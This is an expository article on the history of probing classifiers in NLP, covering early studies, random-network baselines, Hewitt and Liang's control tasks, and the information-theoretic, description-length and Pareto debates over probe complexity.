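# Did critiques of probing change how researchers interpret neural networks?

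## What a probe is, and the first studies, 2015–2018

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) from the output of the layer before. These numbers are called activations, or the network's representation of the input at that layer. A network may compute hundreds or thousands of them for a single word, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they record that the word is a noun or that a statement is false. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict such a property from the activations alone. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, something in the activations correlates with the property.

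Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, began using probes in about 2015. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers in the field published a series of critiques. A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, regardless of what the network has learned, and it can find information that the network never uses. Probes are now used well beyond linguistics, including to detect deception by language models, so it matters whether researchers acted on the critiques.

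### How to train and score a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, defines probing formally. Let *f* be the network under study, *x* an input, and *f_l(x)* the activations at layer *l*. The probe is a second function, *g*, that predicts some property *z*, such as a word's part of speech, from *f_l(x)*.

The researcher first freezes the network's weights so that later steps cannot change them. She then runs a set of labelled examples through the network, such as sentences in which linguists have marked every noun and verb, and stores the activations at the chosen layer. Next she trains *g* on the stored activations and their labels. Finally, she measures how often *g* is right on examples that were not used to train it. Storing the activations saves time because the network does not have to be run again each time *g* needs them. In one of the first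 papers on the method, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) report that they could run about 100 images a second through a large image network, but could read about 6,000 a second from disk once they had saved the activations.

The simplest probes are linear. For each possible label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and it picks the label with the largest result. If *h* is the activations, the output is softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where softmax turns the results into probabilities and *W* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search for the best weights cannot get stuck in a solution that is only better than its neighbours. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, adds one or more hidden layers between the activations and the output. With one hidden layer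 it computes softmax(*W*₂ · relu(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂), where relu replaces every negative number with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe respond to combinations of activations that no weighted sum can pick out, such as when either of two numbers is large but not both. An MLP has more capacity than a linear probe, so it can learn a more complicated mapping by itself.

A probe's accuracy means little without a point of comparison. If nine words in ten are not adverbs, a probe that labels every word "not an adverb" is 90% accurate. For detectors that give each example a score, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest statements scores of 0.6 and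 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

### What a high score could mean

A linear probe can learn to identify nouns even from a network whose activations only identify the current word. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each activation vector would have 10,000 entries, all zero except for a 1 in the position for that word. The vector for "dog" would be no closer to the one for "table" than to the one for "because". But training raises the weight at a word's position when the word is labeled a noun and lowers it when it isn't, so the weights end up as a list of nouns. The probe's accuracy on held-out sentences will be high, because those sentences mostly contain words it was trained on, and most of its mistakes will be on words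 like "run" that can be either a noun or a verb. Since the probe learns which words are nouns from the labels, it can succeed even if the network doesn't represent nouns as a category. Testing it on words missing from its training data would reveal this, because the weights for those words hold no information.

A high probe score might support any of three conclusions. The weakest is that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. This is true of the word-identity network. A stronger one is that the property is easy to extract, meaning that a simple probe can learn to recover it from only a few examples. The word-identity network meets only half of this condition, because a linear probe is enough but must be trained on every word at least once. The strongest is that the network uses the property, so that changing it inside the network would change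 what the network does. The probe's score gives no evidence of this. Testing for use requires an intervention, which means editing the activations and checking the output.

The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, shows how little decodability can mean. No step of processing can add information about the original input, so whatever a layer contains about the nouns in a sentence was already in the raw text. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed out as computer code. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person in danger. In their view, a deep network is valuable because it makes information easier to use, so they were interested in linear probes and in how the score changes from one layer to the next.

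Other early authors were less explicit about which conclusion they meant. According to Belinkov, they took good probing scores as evidence of a representation's "quality" or "readability", or of a property's "extractability", often without defining these terms. He writes that the network's use of what the probe finds was "largely taken for granted" in early work.

### The first studies

Belinkov counts Köhn's *What's in an Embedding?* (2015) as perhaps one of the first two probing studies. It examined word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words and that programs derive from large collections of text. Köhn trained linear classifiers on single vectors in seven languages, including Basque and Swedish, to predict part of speech, case, gender, number, tense and two facts about a word's place in the sentence structure. The classifiers did best on part of speech, with 94.4% accuracy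 for one popular kind of vector. Köhn justified using linear classifiers by arguing that they divide the space of vectors into convex regions, one per class, so high accuracy means that all the nouns, for example, lie together in one region.

Köhn also calculated the score from giving each word its most frequent class in the training data, and treated it as an approximate ceiling. This is correct for fixed vectors, because the vector for "put" is the same in every sentence and cannot reveal the tense of a particular use. But giving each word its most frequent class is the same method as using the noun list in the toy example. His best embeddings came close to the ceiling, which could mean that they captured grammar or that the classifier had learned which vector belongs to which word, since both are possible with high-dimensional vectors.

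Researchers soon turned from fixed word vectors to networks that read whole sentences. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight asked in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* whether a translation network learns the grammar of the source language as a by-product of learning to translate, and which parts it misses. Their tasks included predicting the tense of the main verb and the sequence of phrases at the top of the sentence's parse tree.

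Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed sentence vectors for simpler properties, namely the sentence's length, the words in it and their order. Their probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. They compared vectors made by averaging a sentence's word vectors with vectors from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. They had trained the LSTM to reproduce its input. For the order task, the probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words, and predicted which word came first. It reached up to 91% accuracy with the LSTM vectors. With the averaged vectors it reached 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though an average is the same whatever order the words are in.

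Adi and colleagues then trained the probe on the two words alone, without the sentence vector, a control that many later probing studies left out. For averaged vectors, accuracy fell by only about three points. Most of what looked like information about word order in those vectors was patterns of English that the probe could learn from its training pairs, such as "the" tending to come early and some words usually preceding others. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, the score for averaged vectors dropped to chance. They found a related problem while designing the word-content task. When they drew negative examples at random from the whole corpus, the probe tended to memorise certain words as "present" and others as "absent", so they drew the negatives from words that also served as positives elsewhere.

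Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of work into a standard benchmark in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. It has ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, ranging from predicting sentence length to detecting whether a noun or verb has been replaced with an implausible one. To keep classifiers from succeeding by memorizing words, they made sure that no target word in the tense and number tasks appeared in both the training and test data. They doubted that Shi and colleagues had taken the same precaution. They also reported that logistic regression, a linear probe, came close to their MLP on most tasks, with larger gaps on those that seem to need the most linguistic knowledge. They interpreted positive results confidently, writing that if a classifier can tell the tense, the encoder "is storing readable tense information" in its vectors.

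Other researchers went further and asked what a network computes. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small recurrent networks to work out expressions such as (ten minus (five plus three)), reading them symbol by symbol. There are at least two ways to do this. One is to work out each bracket separately and keep the intermediate results in a stack. The other is to keep a running total and remember whether to add or subtract. These methods produce different numbers at each step, so they trained a linear probe to predict each sequence of numbers from the network's 15 activations. Across 5,000 long expressions, the probe's predictions for the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, compared with 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket results.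 They concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy.

This is better evidence than a single accuracy figure because it compares two rival hypotheses using the same activations and the same type of probe, but it is still correlational. The running total is close to the network's final output, so one would expect to find it in any network that had learned the task. The fit was also poor on expressions that branch to the right. Hupkes and colleagues recognized some of the risks of probing. They used only linear probes so that the probe would read out a result rather than calculate one, and they cautioned that a more complex classifier might infer "features that are not actually used by the network".

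Alain and Bengio had voiced a similar worry about image networks. They compared their linear probes to thermometers placed at many points of a machine. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error of a probe trained to identify the object in the picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way. But some layers have millions of activations, and researchers already knew that a large enough model can fit completely random labels. Alain and Bengio noted that a probe able to do that would give "entirely meaningless" measurements, so they reduced the number of activations each probe received. They thought it premature to use probes with several layers.

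### The random-network baseline

The same paper briefly mentions results from probing a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. A linear probe on the raw pixels got about 8% of the digits wrong, while one on the activations after a few random layers got 2% wrong. Even without training, the network made the digits easier for a linear probe to classify.

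Conneau and colleagues saw the same thing in language. One of their encoders was an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value of each activation. A probe identified the tense of the main verb with 89.2% accuracy when this encoder had random weights and 89.5% after it was trained on English–French translation. On the swapped-word task the figures were 73.3% and 73.2%. On recovering which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 58.3% after training. Training helped with some properties, including whether the subject is singular or plural (85.8% to 90.3%) and the top-level phrase structure (71.8% to 81.9%). They attributed the good scores to the architecture, which "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations", and did not consider that the probe itself might explain them.

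A few months later, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested that possibility in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They mainly wanted to find out which training task teaches a network the most about grammar. They trained LSTMs of similar size on text from the same source to predict the next word (language modelling), translate English into German, predict a neighbouring sentence, or reproduce the input. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, but only up to 5 million for translation. Their baseline was an LSTM with random weights, including random word vectors.

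The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It read the activations for a single word and predicted either the word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, or its "supertag", a detailed description of how the word may combine with its neighbours, from 1,327 possibilities. The labelled data came from a standard collection of about 50,000 newspaper sentences. The study was more than another comparison because the researchers varied the amount of training data and computed a lookup score. They trained each probe three times, on all of the labelled sentences, on 10% and on 1%. The lookup score was the accuracy of giving every word its most frequent tag in the training data. Köhn had used the same calculation as an upper bound, but for networks that see the whole sentence it serves as a baseline.

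| Label and share of probe training data | Lookup by word | Random network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

The figures are percentages of correct labels, taken from the better of each network's two LSTM layers. The best trained network was always a language model that reads in both directions. With all the data, it beat the lookup table by 7.1 points on parts of speech, and the random network beat the table by 3.9. On supertags, the random network gained nearly two thirds as much over the table as the language model did, and it outscored every network trained to reproduce its input. A researcher who had probed only the trained language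 model would have reported 97% accuracy and credited all of it to training.

When the probe is trained on 1% of the data, the language model's score on parts of speech drops by about two points and the random network's by about nineteen, which puts the random network below the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman's explanation was that a random LSTM scrambles the words it reads in the same way every time, so its activations at each word still contain some information about the words nearby. With plenty of examples, a probe can memorise which configurations of words go with which tags, but a few hundred sentences are too few for that.

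They tested this explanation by training new probes to name a neighbouring word from the activations at a given position, with about 1,000 words of middling frequency as the possible answers. The random networks beat every trained network at this and still gave worse results on grammar, so the trained networks' lead on grammar cannot come from word identity alone. The study therefore supported the claim that language models learn syntax, but showed that a high probe score, the usual evidence for it, was inadequate. Some later summaries are harsher. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, cites this study among others for the claim that many badly controlled probes seemed to get more out of random vectors than out of trained ones. That is true when the probe has to name neighbouring words, and for networks trained on some weaker tasks. But the language models that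 read in both directions beat the random network on both grammatical tasks at every amount of data. Those that read only forwards fell just behind it on supertags, by 84.9% to 85.4%, when the probe had all the data.

Zhang and Bowman also found that the first layer of their random networks gave better part-of-speech scores than the second, 93.8% against 90.3%. Earlier work had found the same order in trained translation networks, where it could have been taken as an effect of training. Zhang and Bowman attributed it to the way LSTMs are built.

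Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, extended the warning from probing to practical tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or whether two sentences are paraphrases. They built sentence vectors by combining ready-made word vectors with random weights, and trained only a logistic regression classifier on top. Over ten tasks, the best random method came within 1.7 points on average of InferSent, an encoder trained on large amounts of labelled data. It was 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, though SkipThought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. The method was less random than Zhang and Bowman's, since the word vectors had been trained. The results show that the encoders added little to the information already in the word vectors.

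Wieting and Kiela also cite a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 as a reason why random networks do so well. Mapping data randomly and nonlinearly into a space with many more dimensions makes it more likely that a linear classifier can separate the classes. A classifier on 4,096 numbers also has more weights to adjust than one on 300, and will often score higher for that reason alone, so they insist that a fair baseline must have as many dimensions as the encoder it is compared with. Even a linear probe is not a complete safeguard, because a wide random layer can supply the nonlinearity that the probe lacks.

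By early 2019, anyone who trained probes had an easy check: run the same analysis on a network with random weights and report both numbers. Four signs can show whether a critique like this one had any influence. Later authors may cite it, which takes only a line. They may run the control it calls for. They may redesign the method so that the problem cannot arise, as Adi and colleagues did when they changed their negative examples. Or they may give up or alter a conclusion, as happened with the claim about the layers of translation networks. These signs do not always appear together. Conneau and colleagues ran untrained encoders and reported the scores, but their conclusion that trained encoders capture properties "well above" strong baselines referred to word counts and averaged word vectors.

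## Control tasks and the dispute over probe capacity, 2019–2020

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network but replaced the labels with random ones, to see how much a probe could learn when the activations did not contain the answer. A random-network baseline instead keeps the labels and replaces the network. Their paper started an argument about how complex a probe should be, and by the end of 2020 other researchers had proposed three rival ways of scoring probes.

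### Building a control task

The method relies on the difference between a word type, such as the word "run" in general, and its tokens, the places where it occurs in a text. Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences in which linguists gave every token one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each word type, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely to come up than rare ones. They then gave every token the tag of its type. If "run" drew the tag for determiners, it became a determiner both in "a long run" and in "they run". Next they trained a new probe, of the same design as the original one, to predict these tags from the same activations, and tested it on new sentences. Finally, they subtracted its accuracy from the original probe's accuracy on the real tags and called the difference selectivity.

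The network cannot have learned the random tags, because the researchers assigned them after its training finished. The probe can still do well on new sentences by memorizing a tag for each word, as the probe in the toy example memorized a list of nouns. Its highest expected score is the share of test tokens whose word type appeared in the probe's training data, plus a few correct guesses on the rest.

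The network was ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two LSTM layers that read in both directions. These are the results for its first layer, in percentages of correct tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
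| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe scores 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity is 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer scores 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity is 4.5. Anyone who chose the MLP for its slightly higher accuracy would have chosen a probe that can memorise a tag for almost every word. Selectivity compares a probe's score with what it could have memorised, so it does not show how much of the MLP's accuracy on the real tags came from memorising.

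At the time, the most popular way to keep a probe simple was dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside it to zero at each training step. Dropout raised the selectivity of the linear probe but slightly lowered that of the MLP. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point. The equivalent for the linear probe is to limit the rank of the weight matrix to 10, so the probe must reduce the activations to 10 numbers before it picks a tag. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped, though only at some settings. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common, had far more capacity than they needed.

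The case for simple probes was weaker on a harder task, finding each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They used rules rather than random answers because the parent is a position and sentences differ in length. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using products of their activations, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control task, a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang took the MLP's 3.3-point advantage on the real task as a sign that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure in a form that a bilinear probe cannot read. They thought a researcher might reasonably use an MLP in such cases and adjust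 it to be more selective.

### Which layer of ELMo represents parts of speech better?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang got the same result with a linear probe, 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0 for the first. Control accuracy was 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second, so the probe could memorise tags more easily from the first. That layer is closer to the input, and its activations may make the input word easier to identify. A probe could use the word's identity to tag it correctly even if the first layer represented grammar no better than the second.

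Selectivity also changed the comparison with a random network. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's context-independent word vectors through an untrained LSTM. An MLP probe tagged 97.1% of words correctly from the LSTM's output and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gave no sign that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. The probe's selectivity, however, was 1.6 on the untrained LSTM and 8.8 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang argued that the probe had less access to word identity in the second layer, and so must have relied more on something ELMo had learned.

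In *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), a blog post about the work, Hewitt cautioned that although the result fits the idea that the first layer leads because of word identity, "it does not confirm this hypothesis; it merely reopens the question."

### The case for the strongest probe

A few months later, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the linguistic structure. They argued that the two are the same, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

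Their argument starts from a definition. Researchers often describe probing informally as a way to find out how much information activations hold about a property. Pimentel and colleagues took this literally and used mutual information, the standard measure in information theory. Let *T* be the tag of a word and *R* the activations for it. The entropy H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the activations, in bits, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

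I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

Nobody can calculate H(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. A probe assigns a probability to each possible tag. Its average loss on new examples, the cross-entropy, equals H(*T* | *R*) plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones and is never negative. H(*T*) minus the loss therefore never overestimates the mutual information, so the probe with the smallest loss gives the best estimate, and deliberately weakening a probe makes the estimate worse.

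Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs a baseline, and proposed one of their own. A control function, *c*, takes the activations and throws some of the information away. In their experiments, it replaced the activations for a token with a fixed vector for the word type, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

G(*T*, *R*, *c*) = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

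They measured the gain for a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. FastText, a popular set of fixed word vectors, reduced it to 0.39 bits, and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23. The gain was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. Across eleven languages, BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five. On labels for the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

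In the other six languages, the measured gain on parts of speech was negative. In Turkish it was 0.23 − 0.36 = −0.13 bits. The data processing inequality rules out a negative true gain, because *c*(*R*) is calculated from *R*. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative results to limited training data, which had kept even the best of 50 probes from extracting everything in BERT's activations. Their measurements therefore depended on how easily a probe could learn from a representation, which their definition leaves out.

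The definition also makes it almost trivial to say that a network encodes something. Activations are long lists of real numbers, so two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same ones. Someone with unlimited data and computing power could therefore recover the sentence from BERT's activations. If so, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a researcher knows this before training any probe. The same would be true of an untrained network if it also gave every sentence different activations. With a perfect probe, the gain over word types would only measure how much the rest of the sentence helps in tagging a word. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence, writing that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations."

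They also objected that control tasks don't resemble language, because giving each word type a single tag removes ambiguity: "love" is always a noun or always a verb. The ideal solution, they argued, is a lookup table that assigns the most common tag to unknown words. They also saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people memorise words when they learn a language.

The lookup-table objection is weak, because Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that only memorising could solve. The objection about language learning also misses their point. Memorising may well be part of knowing a language, but they wanted to know whether the network had memorised the information from its training text or the probe had memorised it from the labels.

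The two groups also disagreed about how to interpret one kind of mistake. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspected that it had combined two signals, one for names and one for plurals, to draw a distinction that ELMo did not make. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, so a better probe would be even less misleading. Neither group tested its explanation by changing the activations.

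Pimentel and colleagues saw another way to defend simple probes, similar to Alain and Bengio's, on the grounds that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract. They thought many researchers had this in mind and urged them to define ease of extraction properly, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed a definition the month before, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, based on how many bits it takes to send someone the labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations for every word in a corpus, but only Alice has the labels. If the activations predict the labels, she can use a probe to compress the message instead of sending each label separately. The length of the compressed message, or description length, reflects both how well the probe predicts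 the labels and how hard it is to learn.

Their simpler version of the measure, the online code, works in stages. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the design of the probe, its random starting weights and how to train it. Alice sends the first small block of tags without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the tags. If the blocks end at *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*_S = *n*, and there are *K* possible tags, the total length in bits is

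*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*_i(tags in block *i* + 1 | their activations)

where *p*_i is the probe trained on the first *t*_i tags, and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1. A tag costs one bit if the probe gave it a probability of a half, about 0.014 bits if the probe was 99% sure of it, and almost seven bits if the probe gave it a 1% chance.

Voita and Titov used the same data as Hewitt and Liang, with 950,028 tags in the training set. Without compression, each tag takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits because there are 45 possible tags, so the whole set would take about 5,200 kilobits. Their first block was 0.1% of the data, or about 950 tags, which takes about 5 kilobits. The blocks then roughly doubled in size until a probe trained on half of the data compressed the other half. With ELMo's first layer, the total was 96 kilobits for the real tags (about a tenth of a bit each) and 515 kilobits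 for Hewitt and Liang's random tags (just over half a bit each).

The probe here had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors before the model adds context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Bits for real tags (thousands) | Bits for random tags (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
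| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Accuracy is misleading at layer 0. The probe does better on the random tags than on the real ones, because each word has only one random tag and the word vector identifies the word. But the random tags take almost twice as many bits to encode, since the probe must be trained on most words before it can predict their tags. The real tags follow patterns that it can learn from a few examples. At this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of ten versions of the probe, and description length for none.

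Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the random starting weights. With one set of weights, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second, at 97.48% to 97.31%. With another, the second layer had higher accuracy, at 97.48% to 97.38%. The two layers' description lengths stayed well apart in both cases.

Voita and Titov's other version of the measure, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the tags. Training then removes units that save fewer bits than they take to send. At layer 1, this cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable probe size by hand.

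The measure also widened the gap between trained and random networks. On another corpus, a probe tagged 97.8% of words correctly using ELMo's first layer and 95.7% using a copy with random weights above the word vectors. The online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits respectively, compared with 462 for the word vectors alone. Voita and Titov reported that the random network always had a longer code than the trained one, but in their table, the variational code for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than for ELMo's second layer (56.8).

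However, description length did not settle Hewitt and Liang's question about the two ELMo layers. The first layer has a shorter description length than the second (96 kilobits compared with 115), but part of this advantage could still come from word identity. A probe learns faster from activations that identify the word, whether or not they also represent its part of speech.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

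Later in 2020, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues moved away from the advice to use the strongest probe, although three of them, including Pimentel, had co-written the paper that gave it. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), they argued that choosing a probe only for accuracy or only for simplicity leads to absurd results.

Researchers had paid little attention to a problem with preferring simple probes. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation for tagging parts of speech is the one in the toy network that identifies the current word and nothing else. A very simple probe can do little more than look up the word, and this usually gives the right tag because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. In English, a lookup table built from the training data tagged 86% of words correctly. Anyone who preferred simple probes would therefore have to conclude that a list of words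 encodes more grammar than BERT does.

They proposed training many probes of differing complexity and plotting each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve, and a representation with a higher curve is better for any given complexity. The area under the curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes it in one number, but they advised against reporting that number without the curve.

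Pimentel and colleagues needed a way to measure a probe's complexity. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels among all the tokens, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the shuffled labels it could reproduce. Unlike in a control task, the same word can have different random labels in different places, so memorising them doesn't help the probe with new sentences, and they had to measure accuracy on the training data.

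In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and the word-identity vectors gave better part-of-speech tagging than BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm. The researchers attributed this to the task being too easy, not to BERT knowing less grammar, and tried dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the parent of every word in a sentence. On this task, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for a random vector per word. BERT also beat fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where BERT scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

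This is useful evidence that a task can be too easy to tell representations apart, and that changing the task can matter more than changing the probe. But rank, nuclear norm and memorised labels measure different things, and the paper calls the evaluation of a probe's complexity a "very open problem". The paper criticises description length on similar grounds, because the number of bits needed to send a probe's weights depends on which weights the researcher assumed were likely beforehand, and a researcher could choose assumptions that favour a particular probe.

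### How different were the rival measures?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to show that selectivity and gain are almost the same. They first defended Hewitt and Liang's question by rearranging the formula for a probe's loss:

loss = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL

The loss can be low because the activations hold a lot of information about the tags or because the KL penalty is small. Zhu and Rudzicz equated a small penalty with the probe learning the task. This only partly defends the distinction, because the penalty cannot fall below zero, so even a perfect probe extracts only information that is in the activations, as Pimentel and colleagues had said. The formula does show why comparing two representations is risky, since one may score better only because the probe fits it better.

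Zhu and Rudzicz then expressed both measures in cross-entropy and calculated how far each would be from the true mutual information. Apart from terms that do not depend on the probe, each error was the KL penalty on the real task minus the penalty on the control, so the two measures should favour the same probes.

The proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This assumption fails in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because each label depends on the word, and the word can be identified from the activations. If the labels were independent of the activations, no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, and the MLP would not have predicted 92.8% of the labels correctly.

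The experiments give little support for treating selectivity and gain as equivalent either. Zhu and Rudzicz scored probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings in English, French and Spanish, and compared how the two criteria ranked them. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz called this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within either criterion gave correlations that were just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. This suggests that all of these rankings are unstable. Belinkov nevertheless reports in his review that the two criteria are "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

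A later experiment challenged the idea that a control task measures only the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) replaced the probe with a prompt. They gave the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question, and had it predict a label as the next token. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors at the start of the input. They tested the prompting method, a linear probe and an MLP on both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. Each test used real part-of-speech tags and random tags fixed for each word type.

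| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Random network, real tags | Random network, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two standard checks lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. On the random network, prompting barely beats always choosing the most common tag, which would score 12.6% on the real tags. This suggests the prefix learns very little by itself. But on GPT-2, prompting gets 74.5% of the random tags right, more than either probe, so it has the lowest selectivity of the three methods. Li and colleagues explained the contradiction by noting that every method's accuracy on the random tags fell when they switched to the random network. If only the probe's capacity mattered, that accuracy should have stayed the same.

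Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a control score depends on the network as well as the probe, so researchers cannot measure it on one network and apply it to another. Hewitt and Liang's results had already pointed to this, since the same linear probe memorised more from ELMo's first layer than from its second. They had used the difference to compare the layers. Untrained weights can make memorising either easier or harder. It was easier from Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM than from ELMo, but harder from Li and colleagues' random GPT-2. One possible reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues randomised the whole network.

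### What the dispute settled

By the end of 2021, researchers on both sides had abandoned mutual information as the goal. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) wrote that the 2020 analysis had covered only the case of unlimited data, in which probing is "not fully sensible". They replaced mutual information with a quantity that depends on how many examples the probe has seen. Unlike mutual information, it can be negative, and processing can increase it. With very little data, the probe overfitted to BERT's long vectors and performed worse than it did with no activations.

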